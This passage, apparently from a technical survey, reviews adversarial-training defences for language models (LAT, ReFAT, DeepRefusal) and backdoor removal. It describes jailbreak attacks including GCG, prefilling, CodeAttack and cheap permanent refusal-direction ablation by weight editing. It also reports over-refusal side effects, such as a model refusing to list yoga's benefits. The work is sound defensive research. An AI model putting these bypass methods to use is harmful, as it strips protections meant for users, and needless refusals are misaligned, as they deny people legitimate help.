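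A study of text classifiers also favours LAT. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, trained three language models to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and attacked them with GCG suffixes. GCG succeeded less often after LAT than after CAT on all three:

| Model | CAT | LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.02 |
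| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The comparison isn't quite fair to CAT, since LAT updated all of each model's weights and CAT updated less than 1% as many. LAT also reduced the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered reviews by two or three percentage points.

### Targeted against untargeted perturbations

To test whether the target mattered, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B again with an attack optimized only to prevent refusal. The resulting model did about as well as the targeted one against AutoPrompt and many-shot prompts, but worse against PAIR, which had a success rate of 0.099 instead of 0.033. The largest differences were on prefilling, with success rates of 0.375 for untargeted LAT and 0.068 for targeted LAT, and on GCG, with 0.076 and 0.009.

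On prefilling and GCG, the untargeted version was also worse than refusal training with no attacker, which had rates of 0.135 and 0.039. Making the activations harder to work with is evidently not enough, and can be counterproductive. The untargeted attacker may have mostly found perturbations that led to useless text. The model would then have practised recovering a refusal from damaged activations, but had little practice at stopping a harmful answer already under way, which is needed to resist prefilling. This would not explain why it did worse than the model trained without an attacker, which had no such practice either.

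The untargeted version did less harm to general performance, losing only 0.2 points on MMLU. Its perturbations may have seldom led to harmful answers, in which case training would have changed the model less. This could explain both its weaker protection and its smaller side effects.

Targeted training doesn't require the developer to know how a jailbreak will be worded, but the developer still has to list examples of the answers it would elicit. For jailbreaks, these examples are fairly easy to produce, because a helpful model with weak safety training can write as many as needed.

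### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

Backdoors test the same idea more cleanly, since a secret trigger is by definition a prompt the developer has not written down. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models from a competition on finding backdoors. The organisers had planted a different trigger phrase in each model, so that it would answer harmful requests helpfully in prompts containing that phrase. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove this behaviour without knowing the phrases.

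They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of training on pairs of answers in which one is better. With a perturbation added, its loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO-LAT}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{P(y\mid x,\delta)}{P_0(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{P(h\mid x,\delta)}{P_0(h\mid x)}\right)$$

Here *y* is the harmless answer, *h* the harmful one and *P*<sub>0</sub> the original model without perturbation. *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss is low when the model favours the harmless answer more strongly than the original model did. The attacker minimises the same loss with the answers swapped. Ordinary DPO has no *δ*, and the training improves the model's behaviour only on prompts like those in the data.

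The pairs came from Anthropic's public dataset of harmless and harmful chatbot answers. None came from the backdoored models under their triggers, so the developer needed only a rough idea of what the backdoor did. The attacker perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. In a second set of runs, the researchers added approximate triggers that a competing team had reconstructed. To measure the result, they used the competition's reward model, which gives safe answers higher scores than unsafe ones. These are averages over the five models:

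| Training | Score without trigger | Score with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | −9.3 |
| DPO | 4.0 | −6.3 |
| DPO with LAT | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| DPO, approximate triggers | 3.8 | −5.0 |
| DPO with LAT, approximate triggers | 3.7 | 2.6 |

DPO alone left most of the backdoor in place, and on one model the score with the trigger fell slightly, from −12.1 to −12.7. Adding LAT raised the average score with the trigger almost to what the models had scored on ordinary prompts before any training. The score rose on all five models, though on one it reached only 0.0. LAT without any knowledge of the triggers also did much better than DPO with approximate triggers.

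The triggers still had some effect after LAT (3.9 versus 1.9). MMLU scores fell by less than one percentage point relative to DPO in nearly every case, but by 2.3 points on one model when the researchers added approximate triggers.

Casper and colleagues' untargeted experiments had given much less consistent results on backdoors, and in some runs the backdoors grew stronger. This may be partly because the five backdoors here all led to harmful answers, which the targeted attack was designed to elicit, while those in the earlier experiment produced nonsense sentences. A backdoor that made a model insert security flaws into code would be harder to remove this way, because the developer would first have to suspect that kind of behavior and collect examples of it. This experiment also didn't include a version that perturbed only the embeddings, so it's unclear whether perturbing the hidden layers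 was necessary.

### Settings, and how much depends on them

Sheshadri and colleagues describe LAT as difficult to configure. The choice of data, layers and perturbation size strongly affected the outcome. Training was unstable without regular fine-tuning on harmless data, and a combination of R2D2 with LAT was too unstable to use. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, applied LAT to four newer models as a baseline for a defence of their own. They used the original triples and give the settings in enough detail to repeat:

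- The attacker perturbs the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, with an L2 norm (ordinary length) below 6.
- It takes 16 steps of projected gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001.
- The developer then makes four weight updates at a learning rate of 0.00008, using the AdamW optimiser.
- The updates change only low-rank adapters (LoRA) of rank 64, which are small matrices added to the model while its original weights stay frozen.
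- Training lasts 500 steps.

They tested the models on twelve attacks, including role-play templates and requests that a language model had rewritten to be persuasive. Safety in the table is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score under these attacks. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions, and the fluency score measures how well written its answers to harmful requests are. Each entry gives the score before and after LAT.

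| Model | Safety | IFEval | Fluency | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100.0 → 95.2 | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100.0 → 86.1 | 72.3 → 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 | 68.2 → 58.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100.0 | 74.3 → 72.7 |

The Llama model can barely follow instructions or write clearly, so it is of little use to an attacker or anyone else, despite its apparently near-perfect safety. The Qwen result is more informative. Qwen's average StrongREJECT score under attack fell from 46.7 to 20.5, while its IFEval score fell by less than four points. Perturbations thus removed more than half of the harm from attack styles absent from the training data and left the model nearly as capable as before.

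Assogba and colleagues describe one set of settings for all four models, and tuning each model separately would probably have given better results. Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama-3 model, trained with settings chosen for it, lost only a little on MT-Bench. The table also shows that MMLU can miss side effects. Gemma-2-9B lost less than two points on MMLU but 55 on IFEval.

Sheshadri and colleagues also looked for jailbreaks by hand. They found their Llama-3 model relatively hard to break, but some prompts worked, including one in which the user poses as a student asking about history. That framing resembles the past-tense questions that had got past refusal training. The team made the trained models public, and other researchers have since tried many more attacks on the Llama-3 version.

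### Making the inner loop cheaper

LAT needs far less computation than R2D2, but the attacker still has to run the model forwards and backwards many times for every batch. He and colleagues estimate that an attack of eight gradient steps takes about two thirds of the computation in LAT. They reduced this computation in two ways.

To speed up the attacker, He and colleagues ran it on a smaller copy of the model and applied the perturbations it found to the full model. The copy lacks a quarter of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token position separately. On Pythia-1.4B, this saved about 20% of the computation per training step and raised the success rate of GCG from 26% to 33%. Robustness depended on which neurons they removed and how many. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss, and kept those with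 the highest totals. GCG succeeded 95% of the time when they removed a random quarter instead, and 89% of the time when they used the scores to remove half.

To reduce the compute needed for the defender's updates, they froze the model and trained only a small correction to the hidden activations at one layer. GCG attacks on Pythia succeeded 61% of the time when the correction was applied only to the last token, and 26% of the time when it was applied to the last 20. Corrections at layers near the output worked poorly, probably because the perturbation had already spread through too much of the network.

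Together, the two changes cut computation per step by an average of 29.6% across the three models and trained about 0.01% as many parameters as full LAT. Peak memory use fell by more than half. The resulting classifiers were less robust. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 2% for full LAT, and computation fell by only 16%. On Qwen-2.5-3B, random suffixes succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 6% for full LAT. He and colleagues tested only classifiers, so it is unknown whether this method would teach a chat model to refuse.

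## Training with the refusal direction removed

Most of LAT's extra cost comes from searching for perturbations. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (September 2024; ICLR 2025), Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues replaced the search with a calculation. Their method, ReFAT, computes the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and on harmless requests, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests with that direction removed. Their central claim is that jailbreaks of very different styles all work by suppressing the refusal direction. If that is right, training against this one perturbation could protect a model from many attack styles.

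### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and averaged the residual stream over each set. If *μ* stands for these averages, the refusal direction is

$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}},\qquad \hat r=\frac{r}{\|r\|}$$

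where the hat marks a vector scaled to length 1. Ablation measures how far an activation *a* extends along the direction and subtracts that part:

$$a'=a-(\hat r\cdot a)\,\hat r$$

Suppose activations had only two components, with an average of (3.5, 4) on harmful requests and (0.5, 4) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 0), so the unit direction is (1, 0). A request with activation (3, 4) has a component of 3 along this direction, which ablation removes, leaving (0, 4). When Yu and colleagues use ablation as an attack, they then add back the harmless average along the direction, which gives (0.5, 4). In Llama-3-8B, harmless requests don't centre on zero along the refusal direction, so zero is an unusual value, and zeroing the component noticeably damaged the model's performance in their early tests. Harmless requests lie closer to zero in Gemma-2B, which may be why Arditi and colleagues,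 who zeroed the component, reported no such damage.

Every layer and token position gives a slightly different direction. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on a further 32 requests of each kind and chose one per model. The chosen direction had to stop refusals when removed, cause them when added, and have little effect on harmless requests when removed. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might only stop the model from writing words such as "I cannot".

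With the chosen direction ablated at every layer and position, the models stopped refusing many harmful requests and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma-7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

An attacker who has the weights can make the ablation permanent by editing them, which Arditi and colleagues estimate costs under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. The edited Qwen-7B complied with 79.2% of HarmBench requests, about the same as under GCG (79.5%), which needs a new suffix for each request. The edited Llama-2-7B complied with 22.6% with its default safety instructions and 79.9% without them. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, except on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where they fell consistently.

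Arditi and colleagues say the direction might represent harm or danger, or something without a simple name. The effect of ablating it depends on the model's training. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 0.55 when the training refusals began in 8 different ways, and by at most 0.375 when they began in 16. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), ablation doubled vulnerability to plain harmful requests in all twelve models studied.

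### The evidence for a shared mechanism

Arditi and colleagues had already found one jailbreak that suppresses the refusal direction. They took a machine-optimised suffix that worked on Qwen-1.8B and added it to 128 harmful requests. Activations along the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, whereas random suffixes of the same length left them high. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction normally attend to the request, but they shifted their attention to the suffix. The result covers only one suffix on one small model, and Arditi and colleagues note that earlier work had found a model's representation of harmfulness largely unaffected by such suffixes.

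Yu and colleagues tested four attacks on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and HumanJailbreaks, a fixed set of templates written by people. For each attack, they collected the HarmBench requests on which it succeeded and calculated how it had shifted the mean activation. They compared this shift with the reversed refusal direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

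In the two-component example, suppose a jailbreak moves the activation from (3, 4) to (0.8, 5). The shift is (−2.2, 1), and its cosine similarity with (−1, 0) is 0.91. In the real models, the similarity for all four attacks was well above that of a control direction, which was the difference between the means of two random groups of requests.

This control is fairly easy to beat, because unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity close to zero. A similarity of 0.5 would be far above chance, but three quarters of the shift's squared length would still lie in other directions. Individual prompts could also have worked differently from the average.

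In a second, causal test, Yu and colleagues reran the successful jailbreaks but reset the activation along the refusal direction to its average on the original harmful requests. In the example, (0.8, 5) becomes (3.5, 5), which removes only the jailbreak's effect on refusal. Success rates dropped sharply for all four attacks.

This is stronger evidence, but adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even a question about yoga, so restoring it might block a jailbreak that had worked by some other route. Yu and colleagues did check whether the intervention hurt general performance, and Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score fell only from 7.24 to 7.07. A model that refused everything would have scored much worse. But they write in the text that they measured this with the direction restored, while in the table they label the scores as coming from ablation, so it's unclear which intervention they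 checked.

Coalson and Hong (2026) have since found the same pattern with more attacks in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. All six jailbreaks they tested, including persuasive rewording and changes to word order, reduced activation along the refusal direction, by up to 83%. Suppressing the refusal direction therefore seems to be common among jailbreaks, but many-shot prompts may be an exception. Mishra and colleagues found that these prompts move a model's activations away from those produced by steering it not to refuse.

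### Ablation and the worst case

Yu and colleagues also argue that ablation comes close to the worst perturbation an attacker could find, without any search. To test this, they needed a score for how strongly a model prefers refusing to complying. With *y* for the refusal, *h* for the harmful answer and *δ* for the perturbation, their argument needs the log of the likelihood ratio:

$$z=\log\frac{P(y\mid x,\delta)}{P(h\mid x,\delta)}$$

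If the refusal has probability 0.9 and the harmful answer 0.01, then *z* = log 90 ≈ 4.5. If an attack changes these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.5, *z* falls to log 0.2 ≈ −1.6. The formula printed in the paper is a ratio of two logs, log *P*(*y*) / log *P*(*h*), which the same attack would raise from 0.02 to 3.3, making the model look safer. This is presumably a misprint. The printed test also adds the refusal direction to the activations, although an attacker would subtract it.

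For each HarmBench request that a model refused, Yu and colleagues compared the refusal direction with 99 random perturbations, all of length 1. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked close to the worst of the 100.

But 99 random vectors are a weak comparison. In Llama-3-8B's residual stream, a random vector typically has only about 0.016 of its length along any given direction, and the best of 99 has about 0.04. If small perturbations have roughly proportional effects, a vector with a tenth of its length along the worst direction would usually beat all 99 while being only a tenth as harmful as the worst case. The test shows that the refusal direction is much more harmful than random directions, but showing that it is close to the worst would require comparing it with perturbations found by gradient search, as in LAT.

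Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for refusal directions. Attacks that subtracted these directions were more successful, on average, than attacks that subtracted the difference in means. Ablating either kind of direction was about equally effective, but ablating theirs reduced TruthfulQA scores by 40% less on average. They also found cones of directions, formed by mixing a few basic directions with non-negative weights, in which every direction controls refusal, so a defence would have to cover many directions besides the difference in means.

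Ablation is still a strong attack. Yu and colleagues tested three unmodified models, and ablation succeeded on 53%, 86% and 93% of requests, a higher rate than any of the four prompt attacks achieved on the same model. It is therefore a demanding perturbation to train on, even if it isn't the worst one.

### The training procedure

ReFAT starts from ordinary refusal training and adds the ablation:

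1. Every four training steps, the program draws 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests from the training data, runs the current model on them, and computes a new refusal direction for each layer.
2. With probability *p* = 0.5, it ablates these directions from the model's activations on the harmful requests, in roughly the last three quarters of the layers.
3. It updates the weights to make refusals more likely on harmful requests and helpful answers more likely on harmless ones. It never ablates anything on the harmless requests.

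For a harmful request *x* with refusal *y*, and a harmless request *x*′ with helpful answer *y*′, the loss is

$$L=-p\,\log P(y\mid x,\text{ablated})-(1-p)\log P(y\mid x)-\log P(y'\mid x')$$

Yu and colleagues tried four values of *p* and found that 0.5 gave the best balance between attacked and plain requests. They didn't put the harmless average back during training, because computing it slowed training and brought little improvement. After training, the model runs without ablation.

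Unlike targeted LAT, ReFAT needs no harmful answers, because its loss only rewards refusals. It also has no cap *ε*, since it removes the whole component along the direction, however large. But its attack is much less flexible, because it uses the same directions for all requests, whereas LAT looks for a new perturbation for each one. The attack adapts only when the directions are recalculated, every four steps. If the model starts to rely on a different direction for refusing, the next calculation can find it, provided it shows in the difference between the two averages.

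The training data consisted of 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 ordinary conversations and 150 requests from the over-refusal benchmark XSTest that sound harmful but are harmless. Training made one pass over the data. Longer training made the models more vulnerable on average.

### Results against five attacks

Yu and colleagues tested the models on 400 harmful requests, 200 each from HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three judges. "Templates" are the HumanJailbreaks prompts. Higher MT-Bench scores are better.

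| Model and training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Templates | Ablation | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B**, unchanged | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.07 | 7.13 | 53.3 | 7.24 |
| Refusal training | 4.91 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.45 | 7.22 | 50.8 | 6.85 |
| R2D2 | 4.77 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.30 | 6.27 | 43.9 | 6.66 |
| CAT | 7.39 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.77 | 7.98 | 36.5 | 6.94 |
| LAT | 3.25 | 9.06 | 20.7 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 45.0 | 6.54 |
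| ReFAT | 7.60 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.85 | 5.54 | 10.4 | 6.98 |
| **Mistral-7B**, unchanged | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 | 7.02 |
| Refusal training | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 | 6.70 |
| R2D2 | 5.59 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 44.6 | 6.97 |
| CAT | 9.71 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 | 6.85 |
| ReFAT | 5.79 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 | 6.94 |
| **Gemma-7B**, unchanged | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 | 6.60 |
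| Refusal training | 5.10 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.90 | 44.2 | 6.46 |
| CAT | 4.35 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.10 | 9.35 | 64.4 | 6.50 |
| ReFAT | 5.17 | 11.6 | 8.75 | 6.54 | 9.90 | 18.8 | 6.53 |

The most useful comparison is with refusal training, which used the same requests and refusals but never ablated anything. On Llama-3-8B, refusal training barely changed the success rate of PAIR, while ReFAT cut it to 11.5% and cut GCG's rate by more than half. The same happened on the other two models, so removing one direction during training protected the models against prompts that the data didn't contain. But the protection was uneven. AutoDAN still succeeded on 28.5% of requests against Mistral-7B, and on Gemma-7B the human-written templates worked exactly as often after ReFAT as after refusal training.

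On Llama-3-8B, LAT was more robust than ReFAT to GCG (9.06% against 13.3%) and complied with fewer plain harmful requests, but ReFAT was more robust to PAIR (11.5% against 20.7%). This wasn't a controlled comparison, because Yu and colleagues used the LAT model its developers had released and trained the other models on their own data. They didn't test LAT on Mistral or Gemma.

ReFAT's largest lead over LAT, 10.4% against 45.0%, was under ablation. ReFAT trains on nearly the same perturbation, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar attacks. The result does show that a model can keep refusing without its most obvious refusal direction. LAT's high rate shows that training against perturbations found by gradient search gave little protection against ablation.

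Yu and colleagues also found that, under ablation, the original Llama-3-8B often began with a cheerful remark about the question and then answered it. Ablation made the ReFAT version begin cheerfully too, but it then declined or explained why the request was harmful.

The side effects were small. Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from 65.9 to 65.2 with ReFAT, compared with 63.8 for the LAT model. The ReFAT version answered 97.6% of the XSTest requests, slightly more than the original, though this figure may be inflated because the training data included other XSTest requests. Over-refusal was also rare on MMLU, where the three ReFAT models refused at most 6 of 5,700 questions.

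### The cost

According to Yu and colleagues, ReFAT is about 1,700 times cheaper than R2D2 and 10 times cheaper than CAT or LAT, counting forward and backward passes together. Their own table gives somewhat smaller savings:

| Training | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total | Total relative to ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| ReFAT | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| CAT or LAT | 11 | 11 | 22 | 8.8 |
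| R2D2 | 2,566 | 6 | 2,572 | about 1,030 |

The figure of 1,700 matches the forward passes alone (2,566 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1,711). The advantage over LAT may also be slightly smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that their method uses 9 times as much compute as refusal training, rather than the 11 times listed in this table.

ReFAT's extra half pass comes from recomputing the refusal direction, which takes 64 additional requests for every four batches of 32 examples, or half a request per training example. Gemma-7B's batches held only 8 examples, so by the same calculation it would have needed two extra passes per example, though the table lists half a pass for it too. Either way, ReFAT needs no extra backward passes, and its compute use is much closer to refusal training's than to LAT's.

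### Other languages and colloquial English

Some GCG suffixes still broke the ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B, and Yu and colleagues noticed that these often changed the language or style of the answer. In one example, the model apologised in Italian and then provided the harmful code. In another, it gave the instructions in very casual English, addressing the user as "bro". GCG's search for tokens that work led to these changes, although nobody had set it up to try other languages or slang.

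Yu and colleagues attribute these failures to the requests used to compute the refusal direction. The harmless instructions they averaged differed greatly in style from the prompts that succeeded, so the direction may not capture what makes the model refuse in Italian or in slang. They suggest computing it from requests in more languages and styles, but did not test this.

With ReFAT, the developer doesn't have to write jailbreaks, but the refusal direction is an average over requests that the developer chose. If those requests are all in standard English, the perturbation may cover only standard English. The developer would then still need ordinary requests in many languages and registers, though these are easier to collect than jailbreaks.

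The model may instead have learned to refuse only in the language and tone of its training refusals, which would also explain the examples. In that case, a better refusal direction wouldn't help, and the training refusals would need to vary. The paper gives two examples and doesn't report how many failures involved a change of language, so there isn't enough evidence to choose between the explanations.

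### Attempts to reproduce ReFAT

Yu and colleagues released no code, and two groups had trouble reproducing their results in 2026. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because they could not reliably obtain the reported results. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, rebuilt the method from the paper's description and trained eight models with it. Their attacker estimated the refusal direction afresh on each trained model and edited the weights to remove it. These are the average harm scores under that attack, on a scale from 0 to 1:

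| Model | Unchanged | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.452 | 0.637 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.320 | 0.688 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.121 | 0.570 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.720 | 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.734 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.484 | 0.527 |
| Phi-4 | 0.097 | 0.819 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.647 | 0.582 |
| Average | 0.455 | 0.643 |

ReFAT made five of the eight models more vulnerable to the attack it trains against. It also raised the average harm score under prefilling from 0.339 to 0.503. On an overall score that combines safety, answer quality and MMLU, five models scored worse with ReFAT than with no defence.

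ReFAT helped a little against a stronger attack, an automated tool called Heretic that searches for the most effective way to ablate. Averaged over the eight models, harm under Heretic was 0.820 without a defence and 0.704 with ReFAT. Heretic also raised the scores of the unchanged Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4 to about 0.84, so their low scores under the simple ablation reflect a weakness of that attack.

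The rebuilt version also differed from the original in ways that could matter, since Brugere and colleagues took their refusal data from BeaverTails and their harmless data from Alpaca, a set of simple instructions. They were also comparing ReFAT with a defence of their own. When they searched across 100 trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, ReFAT's best overall score rose from 0.291 to 0.398, still below the unchanged model's 0.503 in the same comparison.

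Their results for LAT agree better with those of Yu and colleagues. LAT reduced average harm under simple ablation only from 0.455 to 0.436, but almost eliminated harm under prefilling. Two independent groups have therefore found that LAT leaves models vulnerable to ablation, but only ReFAT's inventors have reported that ReFAT fixes this. Instead of ReFAT, Coalson and Hong tested DeepRefusal, a later method that ablates the refusal direction at random layers and token positions.

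## Random ablation and how refusal is encoded afterwards

DeepRefusal, introduced in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2025; Findings of EMNLP 2025), keeps ReFAT's idea of training a model to refuse even when its refusal direction is removed. ReFAT recomputes the direction every few steps and removes it from most layers at once, whereas DeepRefusal uses a single direction, computed before training, and removes it at random layers and token positions. The paper's results also bear on whether such training spreads refusal over many directions, which would make ablation harder, or leaves it concentrated in a few.

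### Choosing the direction and removing it

Xie and colleagues chose their direction much as Arditi and colleagues had, by testing candidates on two conditions: adding the direction must cause refusals, and ablating it must stop them. The best candidate, *r̂*, then serves for every layer and for the whole of training. At each step, the program tosses a coin for each layer and another for each token position in that layer, and ablates only where both come up heads. An activation *h* at layer *l* and position *t* becomes

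$$h'=h-Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

where *Q* and *M* each equal 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. With *p* = 0.5, the setting that worked best, the program removes the direction from a quarter of the places on average. It makes separate draws for the residual stream and for the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. Layers that escape ablation can write the direction back, so the model can learn to rebuild its refusal partway through.

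The training data add a second disturbance by starting some refusals after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, which prepares the model for prefilling. The rest of the data are plain harmful requests with refusals, ordinary conversations, and 500 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The algorithm as printed also applies the ablation to the harmless examples, whereas ReFAT does not. Training took about 45 minutes on one A100.

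### Results on four models

The attacks included CodeAttack, which hides a harmful request inside a programming task, and two forms of ablation, one removing the original model's refusal direction and the other removing a direction recomputed on the trained model. The table gives attack success rates in percent. "Prefill training" trains on the same data as DeepRefusal but without ablation, so comparing the two isolates the effect of ablation during training.

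| Model and training | Templates | CodeAttack | GCG | Prefilling | Ablation, original direction | Ablation, own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B**, unchanged | 7.0 | 87.1 | 24.0 | 86.8 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Prefill training | 4.5 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 3.0 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| LAT | 0.5 | 49.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Llama-2-7B**, unchanged | 7.6 | 49.0 | 34.0 | 30.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
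| Prefill training | 2.5 | 1.2 | 20.0 | 0.2 | 16.3 | 80.6 |
| CAT | 2.5 | 4.4 | 14.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | – |
| DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.9 |
| **Mistral-7B**, unchanged | 82.8 | 86.5 | 82.0 | 95.8 | 94.8 | – |
| Prefill training | 10.1 | 92.5 | 40.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 | – |
| DeepRefusal | 1.5 | 73.5 | 8.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | – |
| **Gemma-7B**, unchanged | 10.6 | 89.6 | 46.0 | 17.5 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
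| Prefill training | 2.5 | 73.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

(For Mistral, the "original" direction came from a version that had already had refusal training.)

CodeAttack is the best test of whether the ablation can protect against an attack style missing from the data. Adding ablation cut CodeAttack's success rate from 46.7% to 0.2% on Llama-3 and from 73.9% to zero on Gemma. On Mistral, CodeAttack still succeeded on 73.5% of requests, so the protection depends heavily on the model. Xie and colleagues did not run PAIR or any other attack that rewrites a request in persuasive prose.

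DeepRefusal was tested on translated requests, which bears on Yu and colleagues' suspicion that a refusal direction computed from English requests covers only English. Llama-3 complied with between 20% and 29% of harmful requests in Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam, while the DeepRefusal version complied with less than 1% in each language. The requests were translated from a fixed list and were not optimised against the trained model.

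DeepRefusal barely changed Llama-3's MMLU score and lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 75.4 to 72.4, compared with 60.4 for the LAT model. Its MT-Bench score fell proportionally more, from 6.89 to 5.94, below LAT's 6.52. Prefill training alone lowered that score to 6.28, so most of the loss came from the training data. The DeepRefusal model refused 29% of harmless requests that sound harmful, about the same as LAT (28.5%) but more than prefill training alone (20%).

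### What the random ablation contributes

To see how much ablation the model needs, Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3 with different values of *p*. Since both coins must come up heads, the share of places ablated is *p*². All figures below except *p* are percentages.

| *p* | Places ablated | CodeAttack | GCG | Ablation, original direction | Ablation, own direction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
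| 0 | 0 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 14.0 | 34.0 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 0.8 | 22.0 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 49 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

Ablating 1% of places removed more than two thirds of CodeAttack's successes. Ablating everywhere, which involves no randomness, produced a model as robust as any, but it refused half of the harmless requests. Leaving the direction in place some of the time therefore mainly limits over-refusal. One plausible reason is that a model trained entirely without the direction learns to refuse by other means, and once training ends, both the old and the new signals push it towards refusing. The experiment doesn't show that the places have to be random, because no run ablated the same fixed quarter of them every time.

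At *p* = 0.3, removing the original refusal direction worked on only 11.1% of requests, but removing the model's new one worked on 73.5%. Training had changed which direction refusal depended on without reducing that dependence.

### A fixed direction or a recomputed one

A fixed direction seems to allow this kind of evasion, since the model can avoid the disturbance by refusing along another direction. ReFAT recomputes its directions to prevent that. Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing, but found that the direction became unstable and did not reliably meet the two conditions. Removing a direction that doesn't control refusal leaves the model's refusal intact, so the model learns nothing from the removal.

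They also tried a separate direction for each layer. These are the success rates for the three versions of Llama-3, in percent:

| Direction | CodeAttack | GCG | Prefilling | Ablation, own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| One per layer | 6.7 | 68.0 | 0.4 | 77.4 |
| Recomputed | 7.5 | 14.0 | 76.2 | 75.8 |

The result for recomputed directions calls for some caution. Prefilling succeeded on the recomputed version almost as often as on a version trained without the prefilled examples (83.7%), but recomputing the direction shouldn't cancel the effect of those examples. The recomputed version may have differed in some other way.

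The fixed direction worked well on Llama-3, where attacks that constructed the refusal direction in three other ways also failed against the trained model, with success rates of at most 1.3%. On Llama-2, ablating the original direction never succeeded, but ablating a newly computed one succeeded on 36.9% of requests. All four models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The ablation attacks removed one direction at a time, so these results don't establish what an attacker could do by removing several.

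### Where refusal sits after LAT

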